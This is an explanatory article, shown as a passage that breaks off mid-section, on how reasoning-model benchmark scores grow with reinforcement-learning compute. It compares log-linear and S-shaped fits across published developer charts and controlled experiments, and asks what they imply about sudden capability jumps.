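# Smooth returns to reinforcement-learning compute in reasoning models, and whether they rule out a capability jump

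## What does it mean for reasoning to improve with the logarithm of compute?

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working before they answer. OpenAI presented its first, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included a chart on which o1's score in a mathematics exam rose steadily with compute, the amount of computation spent. The compute axis was logarithmic, so equal distances along it represented multiplying compute by the same factor. Other developers and several university groups have since published similar curves, in which a score rises by roughly the same number of points each time compute grows tenfold. Some researchers take this regularity as a sign that AI capability will not jump without warning, while others think it mainly shows how quickly the compute needed for further progress grows.

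### How developers train a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model with random internal settings reads trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and predicts each next token. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the settings to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The average error of these predictions is the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means a stronger pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that this procedure reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. The resulting model continues text fluently but is not particularly more likely to produce a correct solution than a plausible wrong one.

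Developers then usually fine-tune the model on example answers before training it with reinforcement learning (RL) on verifiable rewards. This stage needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a coding task with a set of tests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025) described it as the major new training stage of 2025, and observed that models trained this way begin to break problems into intermediate calculations without being shown how.

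Each training step in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) begins with 48 mathematics problems, and the model writes 16 separate attempts at each, 768 in all. A checker gives every attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 succeeded, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Finally, the algorithm changes the model's settings to make attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less so. Each step uses new problems, and the longest run had about 7,400 steps.

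If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the average is 0, every attempt scores 0, and the problem contributes nothing to that step. It also contributes nothing if all 16 succeed. So RL can only work on problems that the model already solves some of the time. It starts from a pretrained model because a random one would almost never earn a reward, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

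### Thinking longer and trying more often

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a problem. It increases when the model writes a longer chain of thought (the text before its answer), makes more attempts at the same problem, or runs as several copies in parallel.

OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American high-school students, with one attempt per problem. With the same model, the score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the consensus answer among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. A developer pays for RL once, during training, but pays for test-time compute at every use. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, treats this difference as central.

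Most published curves plot pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a given problem, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems in the test. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore differ widely in pass@k. On a test of ten problems, a model with a 10% chance on every problem has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of about 81%. A model that always solves one problem and never solves the other nine has the same pass@1, but its pass@16 is only 10%.

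Pass@1 and pass@k can even move in opposite directions during training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 16% to 33%, while its pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%. Pass@k also assumes a checker that can recognise the right attempt among the k, whereas OpenAI's system had to pick one answer itself to score its 83% and 93%.

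### Three units for RL compute

Researchers count RL compute in three ways. FLOP are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips carry out. GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. Steps are repetitions of the training cycle described above.

Steps are the easiest measure of compute to record but the hardest to compare across studies. One step in Cheng and colleagues' work covers 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or 8,192 attempts, more than ten times as many as in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Steps also take more compute with larger models. Shen and colleagues needed about 160 GPU-hours for 2,000 steps with a model of 50 million parameters, whereas Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours for 7,400 steps with a model of 8 billion. GPU-hours track cost more closely, but they depend on the type of chip and how well the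 engineers keep it busy, so Shen and colleagues prefer FLOP.

The slope of the curve depends on the unit used to measure compute. Cheng and colleagues fitted the same training run against both GPU-hours and training steps. For the 2024 AIME, their coefficients convert to about 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours and about 18 points per tenfold increase in steps. The slopes differ because the model's attempts grew longer during training, so later steps took more GPU time, and ten times the steps took more than ten times the GPU-hours. Comparing slopes between two laboratories therefore requires checking which unit each one used.

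When applied to RL, all three units leave out pretraining compute, which has often been far larger than RL compute. Khatri and colleagues put the RL training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

### The formula and an example

Shen and colleagues write the relationship in a form equivalent to this:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log10(C / C_ref)

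Here C is the RL compute, R(C) is the score at that compute, C_ref is any convenient reference amount, and R_ref is the score at that amount. Each tenfold increase in C raises the logarithm by one and the score by b, the gain per tenfold. Choosing a different C_ref changes R_ref but not b. Only the compute axis is logarithmic. This pattern is usually called log-linear, although Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that the technical term for such a chart is "linear-log" and proposes "log-x" to avoid confusion.

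Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours of RL and that b is 10 points.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Score | Extra GPU-hours since the row above | Extra GPU-hours per point gained | Rate of gain at this level (points per 100 GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | – | – | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 | 900 | 0.043 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 0.0043 |
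| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 | 90,000 | 0.00043 |

From each row to the next, the score rises by 10 points and the last column falls by a factor of ten. In general, the slope of the curve at compute C is b / (C × ln 10), or about 0.43 × b / C, so the gain from one more GPU-hour is inversely proportional to the GPU-hours already used. Doubling compute adds about 3 points at any level, because log10(2) is about 0.3, but doubling from 1,000 GPU-hours takes 1,000 more, while doubling from 500,000 takes 500,000 more.

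A logarithmic axis makes this hard to see. On a linear axis with one centimetre for every 1,000 GPU-hours, the four rows of the table would sit at 1 centimetre, 10 centimetres, 1 metre and 10 metres, and the curve through them would look almost flat for most of its length.

The value of b depends on the benchmark as well as the model. In the run where Cheng and colleagues found a gain of 13 points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours on the 2024 AIME, the fitted gain on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, was only about 3 points. The formula also applies only to a fixed training recipe, and a better recipe puts the model on a different curve.

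### Where the formula has to fail

A score capped at 100% cannot follow the formula forever. In the example, the model reaches 100% after six tenfold increases in compute, at a billion GPU-hours, and a seventh would give 110%. Cheng and colleagues describe the log-linear law as unbounded for this reason. The real curve has to bend before the limit, which gives an S-shape with a fairly straight middle on a logarithmic axis.

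The formula also breaks down at low compute. In the example, the score falls to 0% at a tenth of a GPU-hour, four tenfold decreases from the starting point, and is negative below that. The logarithm is undefined at zero compute. Researchers therefore leave the beginning out of their fits. Cheng and colleagues drop the measurement at zero compute, and Khatri and colleagues generally start after about 1,500 GPU-hours. So a log-linear curve describes a middle range of compute, and the width of that range has to be measured in each case.

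A bend near the top may only mean that the test has run out of problems the model gets wrong, while the model itself keeps improving. Shen and colleagues saw this with their chess language models. On easy puzzles, the stronger models approached the ceiling and their measured gains per tenfold increase in compute shrank, so the main results were fitted on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

### Three meanings of "jump"

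People who ask whether AI capability could jump may mean any of three things, and a log-linear curve has different implications for each.

A jump against compute is a gain much larger than the fitted curve predicted. In the example, a run of 100,000 GPU-hours would be a jump if it scored 85% instead of the predicted 60%. The size of the gap required is a matter of judgement, but it should at least exceed the ordinary scatter of the points around the line. Such a jump might come from a new recipe. Khatri and colleagues, for instance, raised the plateau of their fitted pass-rate curve from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. If the curve has predicted results well, that is direct evidence against such jumps, as long as the recipe stays the same.

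A jump in time is far more progress in a few months than the earlier trend gave in the same period, however much compute the developer used. The formula allows this, because progress per year is b multiplied by the number of tenfold increases in compute per year. If b is 10 points, a developer who goes from half a tenfold increase a year to three goes from 5 points a year to 30 while staying on the same line. Forethought discusses a real case that is hard to interpret for this reason. OpenAI's o3 came out within months of o1 and scored up to 88% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, where o1 had reached 32%. But the 88% run used more than 1,000 times the test-time compute of o1's cheapest setting, and OpenAI had tuned o3 for the test. Nobody had run the two models at equal compute, so it was impossible to tell from the published scores how much of the gain came from a better model.

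Compute can also become cheaper. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point against pessimistic readings of the curves. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware improves by a factor of 1.4, effective compute grows tenfold about every 1.6 years, even if spending on compute stays a constant share of the economy. With the invented b of 10 points, scores would rise by about 6 points a year.

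A jump in a single ability means that one skill goes from almost absent to reliable within a short stretch of training. A smooth average can hide many such jumps. Suppose a test has 100 kinds of problem, and the model learns each kind abruptly, ten of them at scattered points during each tenfold increase in compute. The overall score then rises by 10 points per tenfold increase, roughly a straight line against the logarithm of compute, even though no single skill improved gradually. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that found sudden transitions on some problems during RL and complete failure to learn on others.

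It is therefore possible to answer "no" for one kind of jump and "yes" for another on the same evidence.

### Two readings of the same line

On the reassuring reading, it matters most that the points fall on a line at all. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced its reasoning model, reports "smooth, predictable gains" from RL and log-linear growth in both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems. Microsoft AI (2026) designed its RL framework to sustain log-linear improvement over many thousands of steps. Khatri and colleagues want to forecast a long run from its early part, as developers have long done in pretraining. If that works, a developer can estimate what a tenfold larger run will achieve before paying for it, and a much more capable model should be less of a surprise.

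The other reading emphasizes how much compute each gain requires. Forethought calls exponentially rising cost characteristic of brute force, though it allows that refined methods can have it too, and adds that computer scientists often treat such costs as a sign that a problem is intractable. Ord applies the point to RL, arguing that the early gains were affordable only because developers began with very little RL compute, and that by October 2025 they were close to the point where each further tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply the whole cost of training.

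## What do the curves published by AI developers show?

Frontier AI companies rarely publish training curves. The public evidence for their largest models consists mainly of OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, Meta's plots for Muse Spark, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI have published more detailed curves for a smaller model that anyone can download.

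### OpenAI's plots for o1

OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 includes two scatter plots of pass@1 accuracy on AIME, one against train-time compute, which OpenAI equates with the amount of RL, and the other against test-time compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI omitted the compute values.

OpenAI also gives a baseline in the text around the plots. GPT-4o, its earlier general-purpose model, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average, against 74% for o1 with one attempt. A table at the end of the announcement lists GPT-4o at 9.3% for one attempt and 13.4% for the consensus among 64 attempts, and OpenAI does not explain where the 12% comes from. o1's single-attempt score was at least 60 points higher than any of these GPT-4o scores.

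Ord estimated the missing slopes from the image. In the original post, Ord judged that each horizontal axis covers almost exactly a hundredfold range of compute. Ord's revised paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), adds a version of the chart on which OpenAI printed relative amounts of compute, and these confirm the range. Ord reads accuracy as rising over that range from about 33% to 66% with RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% with test-time compute. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase adds about 16 points for RL compute and about 30 for test-time compute.

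Ord's readings are rough because he took them by eye. He puts the top of the test-time plot at about 80%, while o1's reported single-attempt score on the 2024 exam was 74%. OpenAI may have plotted a different set of AIME problems, or the reading may be a few points high. If the true figure were 74%, the gain would be 27 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 30. Errors of three points at each end, in opposite directions, would change either slope by three points. The RL slope would still be well below the test-time slope, and Ord's later argument about cost depends only on that difference.

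The test-time slope also has some support outside OpenAI's plot. Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in test-time compute takes several other models from about 20% to 80% on reasoning tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, does this on another set of AIME problems, and several OpenAI models follow about the same slope on ARC-AGI-1. Ord also notes that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one.

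The gain from test-time compute depends heavily on how the developer uses it. The right-hand plot shows the effect of longer thinking in a single attempt. When OpenAI instead gave o1 64 attempts and took the consensus answer, the score rose by 9 points, or only about 5 points per tenfold increase in attempts. The gain may be smaller partly because o1 started at 74%, which left few problems unsolved. Extra attempts helped much more in programming, where a grader can confirm a correct solution. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Fifty randomly chosen submissions per problem would have earned 156 points on average, and 10,000 submissions earned 362. Two measurements are too few to tell whether the score rises in a straight line between them.

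### The longer curve for o3

OpenAI showed a longer RL curve in the video that launched o3 in April 2025. The curve covers o1 and o3 on another version of the AIME test. The o1 data span three tenfold increases in compute, and o3 adds a fourth. Ord reads the curve as rising from about 26% to 88% accuracy over the whole range, again about 16 percentage points per tenfold increase.

The presenters did not explain the compute axis. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that the axis most likely shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME. If the axis included pretraining, that version would have had only a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute, and a model trained that little would probably do very badly on the test.

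| Chart | Compute on the axis | Range | AIME accuracy (Ord's reading by eye) | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 | RL | 100× | about 33% to 66% | about 16 points |
| o1, September 2024 | Test-time | 100× | about 20% to 80% | about 30 points |
| o1 and o3, April 2025 | Probably RL | 10,000× | about 26% to 88% | about 16 points |

The agreement between the two RL slopes is the best evidence in OpenAI's charts that the trend continued. It is weaker than two independent measurements, because o1 appears on both charts and only the last tenfold increase in compute, which comes from o3, is new. OpenAI has not said whether o3 started from the same pretrained model as o1 or used the same training recipe, so the o3 points may not show how a single recipe scales with compute.

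Longer thinking may account for part of the rise too. In its written announcement of o3, OpenAI (2025) says it increased both training compute and "inference-time reasoning" by an order of magnitude. If the o3 points on the chart come from a model that thought for longer than o1, the slope against RL compute includes some of the gain from longer thinking. The chart doesn't show how long either model thought.

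OpenAI's statements about these results are more general than the charts. In the o3 announcement, OpenAI wrote that large-scale RL follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend it had seen in pretraining. This means that scores keep rising with compute, which is true of many curves that are not log-linear. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, its researcher Nat McAleese credited the improvement over o1 to a larger scale of RL, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

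### Open curves from T1

The o1 plots vary one kind of compute at a time, while Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, varied both. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on written solutions that included mistakes and their corrections. They then trained it with RL, sampling 64 attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, the original model scored 13.6%, the fine-tuned model 24.9%, and the model after RL 50.6%.

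To measure the effect of thinking time, they cut off the model's chain of thought at different lengths and had the original Qwen model write an answer from the truncated reasoning. They repeated this with versions saved at different points in the RL run. At every thinking length, more RL gave a higher score. The fully trained model's accuracy on AIME rose from 30% to 50% with longer thinking. The model without RL and the model after 30% of the RL steps gained almost nothing from the extra length.

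So the gain from test-time compute depends on how much RL the model has already had. The gain of 30 points per tenfold increase in test-time compute on OpenAI's right-hand plot applies to o1 after its training, and an earlier version of o1 might have had a much flatter line. A rising RL curve therefore reflects both better performance at a fixed thinking length and a greater ability to use longer thinking, which RL tends to produce anyway.

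T1 provides much less evidence on whether the RL curve is a straight line. Hou and colleagues report RL compute as a share of training steps, and going from 30% to 100% of the steps is an increase of only about half an order of magnitude. Over so short a range, a handful of points cannot show whether the curve is straight on a logarithmic axis or on an ordinary one. The experiment supports steady improvement with more RL, and an interaction between RL and thinking time that OpenAI's separate plots could not show.

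### Meta's plots for Muse Spark

Meta's April 2026 announcement of Muse Spark contains the most explicit published claim by a large developer that RL returns are log-linear. On the training problems, both pass@1 and pass@16 grow log-linearly with RL compute, which the plots measure in steps. In a second plot, of problems kept out of training, Meta claims only that accuracy "smoothly improves".

The log-linear claim applies only to scores on the training problems. Rising scores there could partly reflect memorisation, particularly if the model sees the same problems more than once, so the separate test set is better evidence of improved reasoning. Meta does not name that test set or give the slope of either curve.

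Meta interprets the joint rise of pass@1 and pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of solutions it tries. The rise in pass@16 is some reassurance, since Cheng and colleagues saw pass@1024 fall while pass@1 rose, but 16 attempts is a weak test of range. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has only about a 15% chance of being solved at least once in 16 attempts, but is almost certain to be solved in 1,024. RL could therefore remove many such rare successes with little effect on pass@16.

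Meta plotted its results against RL steps rather than FLOP, and the compute per step varied. Meta penalised long thinking during RL, and on AIME the model's chains of thought grew, then shortened sharply, then grew again, which changed the compute used in each step. A line that is straight against steps would therefore probably bend somewhat if plotted against FLOP.

### What Anthropic and others report

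In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Anthropic's chief executive that RL had no publicly known scaling law, meaning a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute. Amodei answered that other companies had published results on mathematics contests in which performance was log-linear in the length of training, and that Anthropic saw the same on "a wide variety of RL tasks". He said RL scaled in the same way as pretraining.

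Amodei's statement matters because it is the only one from a frontier developer that extends log-linear returns well beyond mathematics. But he gave no slopes, range of compute or list of tasks, so nobody outside Anthropic can check how straight the lines are or which tasks are missing. He also has an interest in persuading customers and investors that more compute will bring more capability.

Patel's premise was fair for frontier models. Khatri and colleagues had published fitted RL curves the previous autumn, but for much smaller models. Epoch AI also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, where a figure shows accuracy rising roughly log-linearly with training steps.

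Ord argues that the pattern probably holds across the industry, because other leading companies' models perform roughly as well as OpenAI's, which suggests that none of them gets notably better returns from RL. This inference is weak without knowing how much compute each company used, since a company with a steeper curve and less compute could reach the same score as one with a flatter curve and more compute.

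### Absolute compute

None of these developers' charts gives RL compute in FLOP or GPU-hours. They show the gain from each tenfold increase, but not whether the last one raised a company's spending from $1 million to $10 million or from $100 million to $1 billion. Epoch AI adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company counts training compute for reasoning models.

Outside estimates do not fill the gap very well. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, or about 20% of pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues estimated 3.75% for the closely related R1-Zero. The estimates differ by a factor of about five, even though DeepSeek is unusually open about its methods.

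A few companies have given relative figures. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the AI coding company scaled RL 20 times further for this model than for its predecessor, starting from the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. These figures at least compare the RL stage with a known reference, which OpenAI's charts do not do.

### Runs that failed

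Developers publish curves from training runs that worked. Meta reports smooth gains in the same passage where it calls large-scale RL "notoriously prone to instability," so it presumably had unstable runs before the smooth one.

The T1 experiments give some idea of such failures. Hou and colleagues normally gave a negative reward to repetitive, garbled or overlong answers. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model without this penalty, its answers became much longer after about 100 steps, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 79.2% at step 80 to 76.4% at step 120. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.2% over the same steps. Sampling settings, which control how varied the model's attempts are, had larger effects. AIME accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 29.3% across the five reported combinations. This range is as large as the gain Ord estimates from a tenfold increase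 in OpenAI's RL compute, but the models are very different, so the comparison is rough.

A smooth published curve suggests that once a developer has found a stable recipe, more compute brings steady gains. It does not show how often developers find such a recipe, or how much they spend looking. Epoch AI points out that a reasoning model could cost far more in total than its main training run if the company needs many parallel experiments to find which problems and techniques work.

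### Tasks that nobody plotted

Ord knows of no OpenAI training curves for any benchmark other than AIME. AIME suits RL unusually well, since every answer is an integer that a program can check, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 was much smaller on other tests. OpenAI's own table has single-attempt scores for all of these:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65 points |
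| Graduate-level physics questions | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33 points |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions | 40.2% | 64.7% | 25 points |
| Graduate-level biology questions | 61.6% | 69.2% | 8 points |
| MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 88.0% | 90.8% | 3 points |

These differences are not slopes, because the two models differ in more than RL compute, and MMLU had little room left for improvement. But o1 also gained little in biology, where there was plenty of room. OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks. If a company plotted quality of writing against RL compute, the line might be nearly flat. The published curves don't show whether this is so, and the only relevant developer statement is Amodei's remark about a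 wide variety of tasks.

### The end of the plotted range

The o1 chart covers two tenfold increases in RL compute, and the o3 chart covers four. Ord presumes that the straight lines are the middle of a larger S-shaped curve, but the charts don't show where that curve starts to flatten.

The AIME curve must flatten soon, because a line that has reached 88% and rises 16 points per tenfold increase in compute would pass 100% after roughly another sixfold increase. OpenAI had already come close to that limit by other means. At the December 2024 preview, it reported that o3 scored 96.7% on the 2024 exam, as Willison recorded at the time. The o1 score beside it, 83.3%, matches OpenAI's earlier consensus score for 64 attempts, so the o3 figure is probably not a single-attempt score either. By April 2025, o3 with Python solved 98.4% of the 2025 problems in one attempt, and the smaller o4-mini solved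 99.5%. OpenAI warns against comparing these with scores from models without tools, since a computer makes the exam considerably easier.

AIME is therefore now nearly useless for finding out whether the line continues or for detecting a jump. A model far more capable than o3 could add at most 12 points to OpenAI's chart, which is less than a tenfold increase in compute normally adds lower on the line. Harder tests leave more room for improvement, but a developer who switches to one has to measure the line again from the beginning.

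## Do controlled experiments find a straight line or an S-shaped curve?

Several research groups have trained smaller models with RL, recorded the compute, and fitted formulas to the scores. While a run is still improving quickly, a straight line and an S-shaped curve fit about equally well. The longest run with a language model leveled off at a pass rate of about 65%. Where a run levels off depends on the model and the training recipe, so the curve from one run is weak evidence of what a different recipe could reach.

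### The S-shaped law

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems, and every 100 steps the model made 16 attempts at each of them. They fitted the average pass rate with this formula:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

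C is the RL compute in GPU-hours, and R0 is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain from R0 to A. B is the steepness, and a larger B means that the gain happens over a narrower range of compute. With a B of 1.7, for example, the model has made 2% of its gain at a tenth of C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid.

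The table gives some of the fitted values. The last column, calculated from B alone, is the factor by which compute must grow for the model to go from 10% of its gain to 90%.

| Run | Midpoint C_mid (GPU-hours) | Steepness B | Ceiling A | Growth in compute from 10% to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 768 attempts per step | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | 10× |
| 2,048 attempts per step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 13× |
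| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | 10× |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% | 14× |
| Coding problems, in a run that mixed mathematics and coding | 1,675 | 1.09 | 61.5% | 56× |

On mathematics, these models made most of their progress within little more than one tenfold increase in compute. In OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3, by contrast, accuracy was still rising at about the same rate after four tenfold increases. An S-curve from 0% to 100% would need a B of only about 0.33 to pass through the two ends of that chart, as Ord read them, whereas Khatri and colleagues' values for mathematics range from 1.65 to 2.44.

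The difference may come from how the extra compute was used. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, it went to more passes through the same problems, with the same model and settings. The points on OpenAI's chart come from at least two models, which may differ in more than RL compute. AIME is also a different test from the held-out problems, so the two slopes are not strictly comparable. But if this explanation is right, the long straight line joins points from several curves, each of which would have flattened if OpenAI had kept training without changing anything else.

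### Why they rejected a power law

Researchers usually fit pretraining curves with a power law. For a pass rate, the formula is R = A − D / C^B, where A is the ceiling and C is compute, so the distance to the ceiling shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues tried this on their longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off near 65%. The power law gave a ceiling of 100% when they fitted it to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74% when they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times.

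The two formulas become the same at high compute, and a power law fitted only to a late stretch, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, gave the right ceiling. That is little help in forecasting a long run from a short one. The comparison is also a reason for caution about extrapolation in general. Both formulas were fitted to the same data, up to half of the final compute, and their predictions of the model's final performance differed by 35 points.

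The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the pass rate follows the S-curve only after the first pass through the problems. During that first pass, it rises quickly and almost in proportion to compute. Pretraining researchers leave out an early phase for a similar reason. Khatri and colleagues chose the cut-off by trial. A later cut-off left too few points, and an earlier one often added noise, especially in unstable runs.

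In the stable runs, the cut-off hardly changes the fitted ceiling. For the longest run, fits that started at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours and stopped at 50,000 all gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and a fit to the whole run gave 65.5%. Three repeated runs of the standard recipe suggested an error margin of about 2 points. The cut-off does affect which part of the S-curve the data can confirm. The fitted values imply that the standard recipe has already made about a quarter of its gain by 1,500 GPU-hours, so data from after that point mostly test the upper part of the curve.

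### How well short runs predicted long ones

Khatri and colleagues tested forecasts by fitting a curve to the early part of a run, extending it, and then continuing the training. They used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict up to 16,000 in their comparisons of recipes, the first 50,000 to predict 100,000 in the longest run, and the first 16,000 to predict 45,000 for Scout. In each case the later points fell close to the predicted curve.

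These are real forecasts, but fairly easy ones. By the fitted values, the model in the longest run had made about 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Even if its pass rate had started at zero, the curve predicted a rise of only about 3 points during the second half, with an error margin of 2. For Scout the predicted rise was at most 6 points. So the tests mainly showed that a run that had nearly levelled off stayed level. This is useful to know, since many RL runs collapse, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the ceiling before the curve began to bend. The fits that Khatri and colleagues report for the longest run all include data up to at least 50,000 GPU-hours, about five times the fitted curve's midpoint.

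The forecasts also concern problems from the same source as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues chose this deliberately, as pretraining researchers do. They found that scores on the 2024 AIME also rose with compute, but with small batches those scores stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. An accurate forecast of the held-out pass rate therefore does not guarantee an accurate forecast of the AIME score.

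### What moved the ceiling

A recipe can change the speed of progress, the ceiling or both. Khatri and colleagues tried to separate these effects by changing one choice at a time, first in a basic recipe and then in their final one, ScaleRL.

Several changes to the basic recipe moved the ceiling, including the more precise arithmetic mentioned earlier and a different loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model's settings. Two newer loss functions, GSPO and CISPO, reached much higher ceilings than the established DAPO, and changing a single constant in DAPO also moved its ceiling. Ignoring problems on which all attempts had the same result also helped, as did dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

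Other changes mainly affected speed. The clearest example was letting some chips write new attempts continuously while others update the model, which cuts idle time. Khatri and colleagues report in their main text that this arrangement left the ceiling about the same, but in an appendix they describe it as one of the few choices that move the ceiling. Different ways of scaling the rewards gave similar results.

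After combining the best choices into a final recipe, the researchers reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Nearly all the ceilings stayed within the 2-point margin, and the reversals mainly slowed training. Precise arithmetic, which was worth 9 points on the basic recipe, made little difference here. Several fixes may therefore repair the same weakness, and their gains can't simply be added together.

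More attempts per step, longer answers and a larger model still raised the ceiling of the final recipe, as the first table shows. More attempts and longer answers slowed early progress. The run with longer answers reached its midpoint after 11,272 GPU-hours, compared with 2,542 for the standard recipe, and overtook it only later. A developer who compared the two after a short run would have chosen the standard recipe, despite its lower ceiling. The larger model did better both early and late in training, and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

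Most recipes failed before their performance could trace a full S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's recipe after about 6,000. Recipes usually failed because too many answers hit the length limit. Once 10% to 15% did, performance typically fell and did not recover.

### A straight line that lasted, and one that didn't

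Cheng and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B in two runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps, measuring compute in GPU-hours, then continued both runs to step 350. Because later steps took longer, this nearly doubled the compute.

Within the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. Both had an average R² above 0.99, so on average they accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the scores. The similarity is expected if the straight line approximates the middle of an S-curve, and Cheng and colleagues derive both shapes from the same simplified model of training.

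The two formulas' predictions diverged only in the extra 150 steps. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, and the S-curve fit it better on two mathematics tests (MATH500 and AIME), a planning test and the average of all the tests, while the straight line increasingly overestimated the scores.

The mathematics run may have stopped before the curve bent, so it does not show that the straight line is the true shape. The run was also short. On the 2024 AIME, the fitted line for Cheng and colleagues' model predicts a gain of about 4 points from doubling GPU-hours, so an S-curve that had just begun to bend would differ from it by only a point or two. It is also unclear why adding about 10% more problems, in another subject, would make the scores level off sooner. With only one run of each kind, chance could explain some of the difference.

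Mathematics scores generally followed the two formulas' predictions, but coding and planning scores departed from them more, and scores on individual tests were less stable than their average. Khatri and colleagues had tested their forecasts only on problems like those in training, so this result is more relevant for predicting a model's general ability.

### Model size

The training curves also shift with model size. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) applied the same RL procedure to the Qwen2.5 family, which has seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained 63 models on more than 50,000 math problems, sorted from easy to hard. They ran each configuration three times and tested on 500 held-out problems from the same source.

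They fitted a third formula. It uses the error rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, and makes log L fall in a straight line as log C rises:

log L = −k × log C + E

Here E sets the starting level and k the speed of learning. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. If k were 0.1, for example, a model that starts at a pass rate of 40% would reach 52%, 62% and 70% after three tenfold increases, so the gains would shrink from 12 points to 10 and then 8. Tan and colleagues also call this "log-linear", although here both axes are logarithmic.

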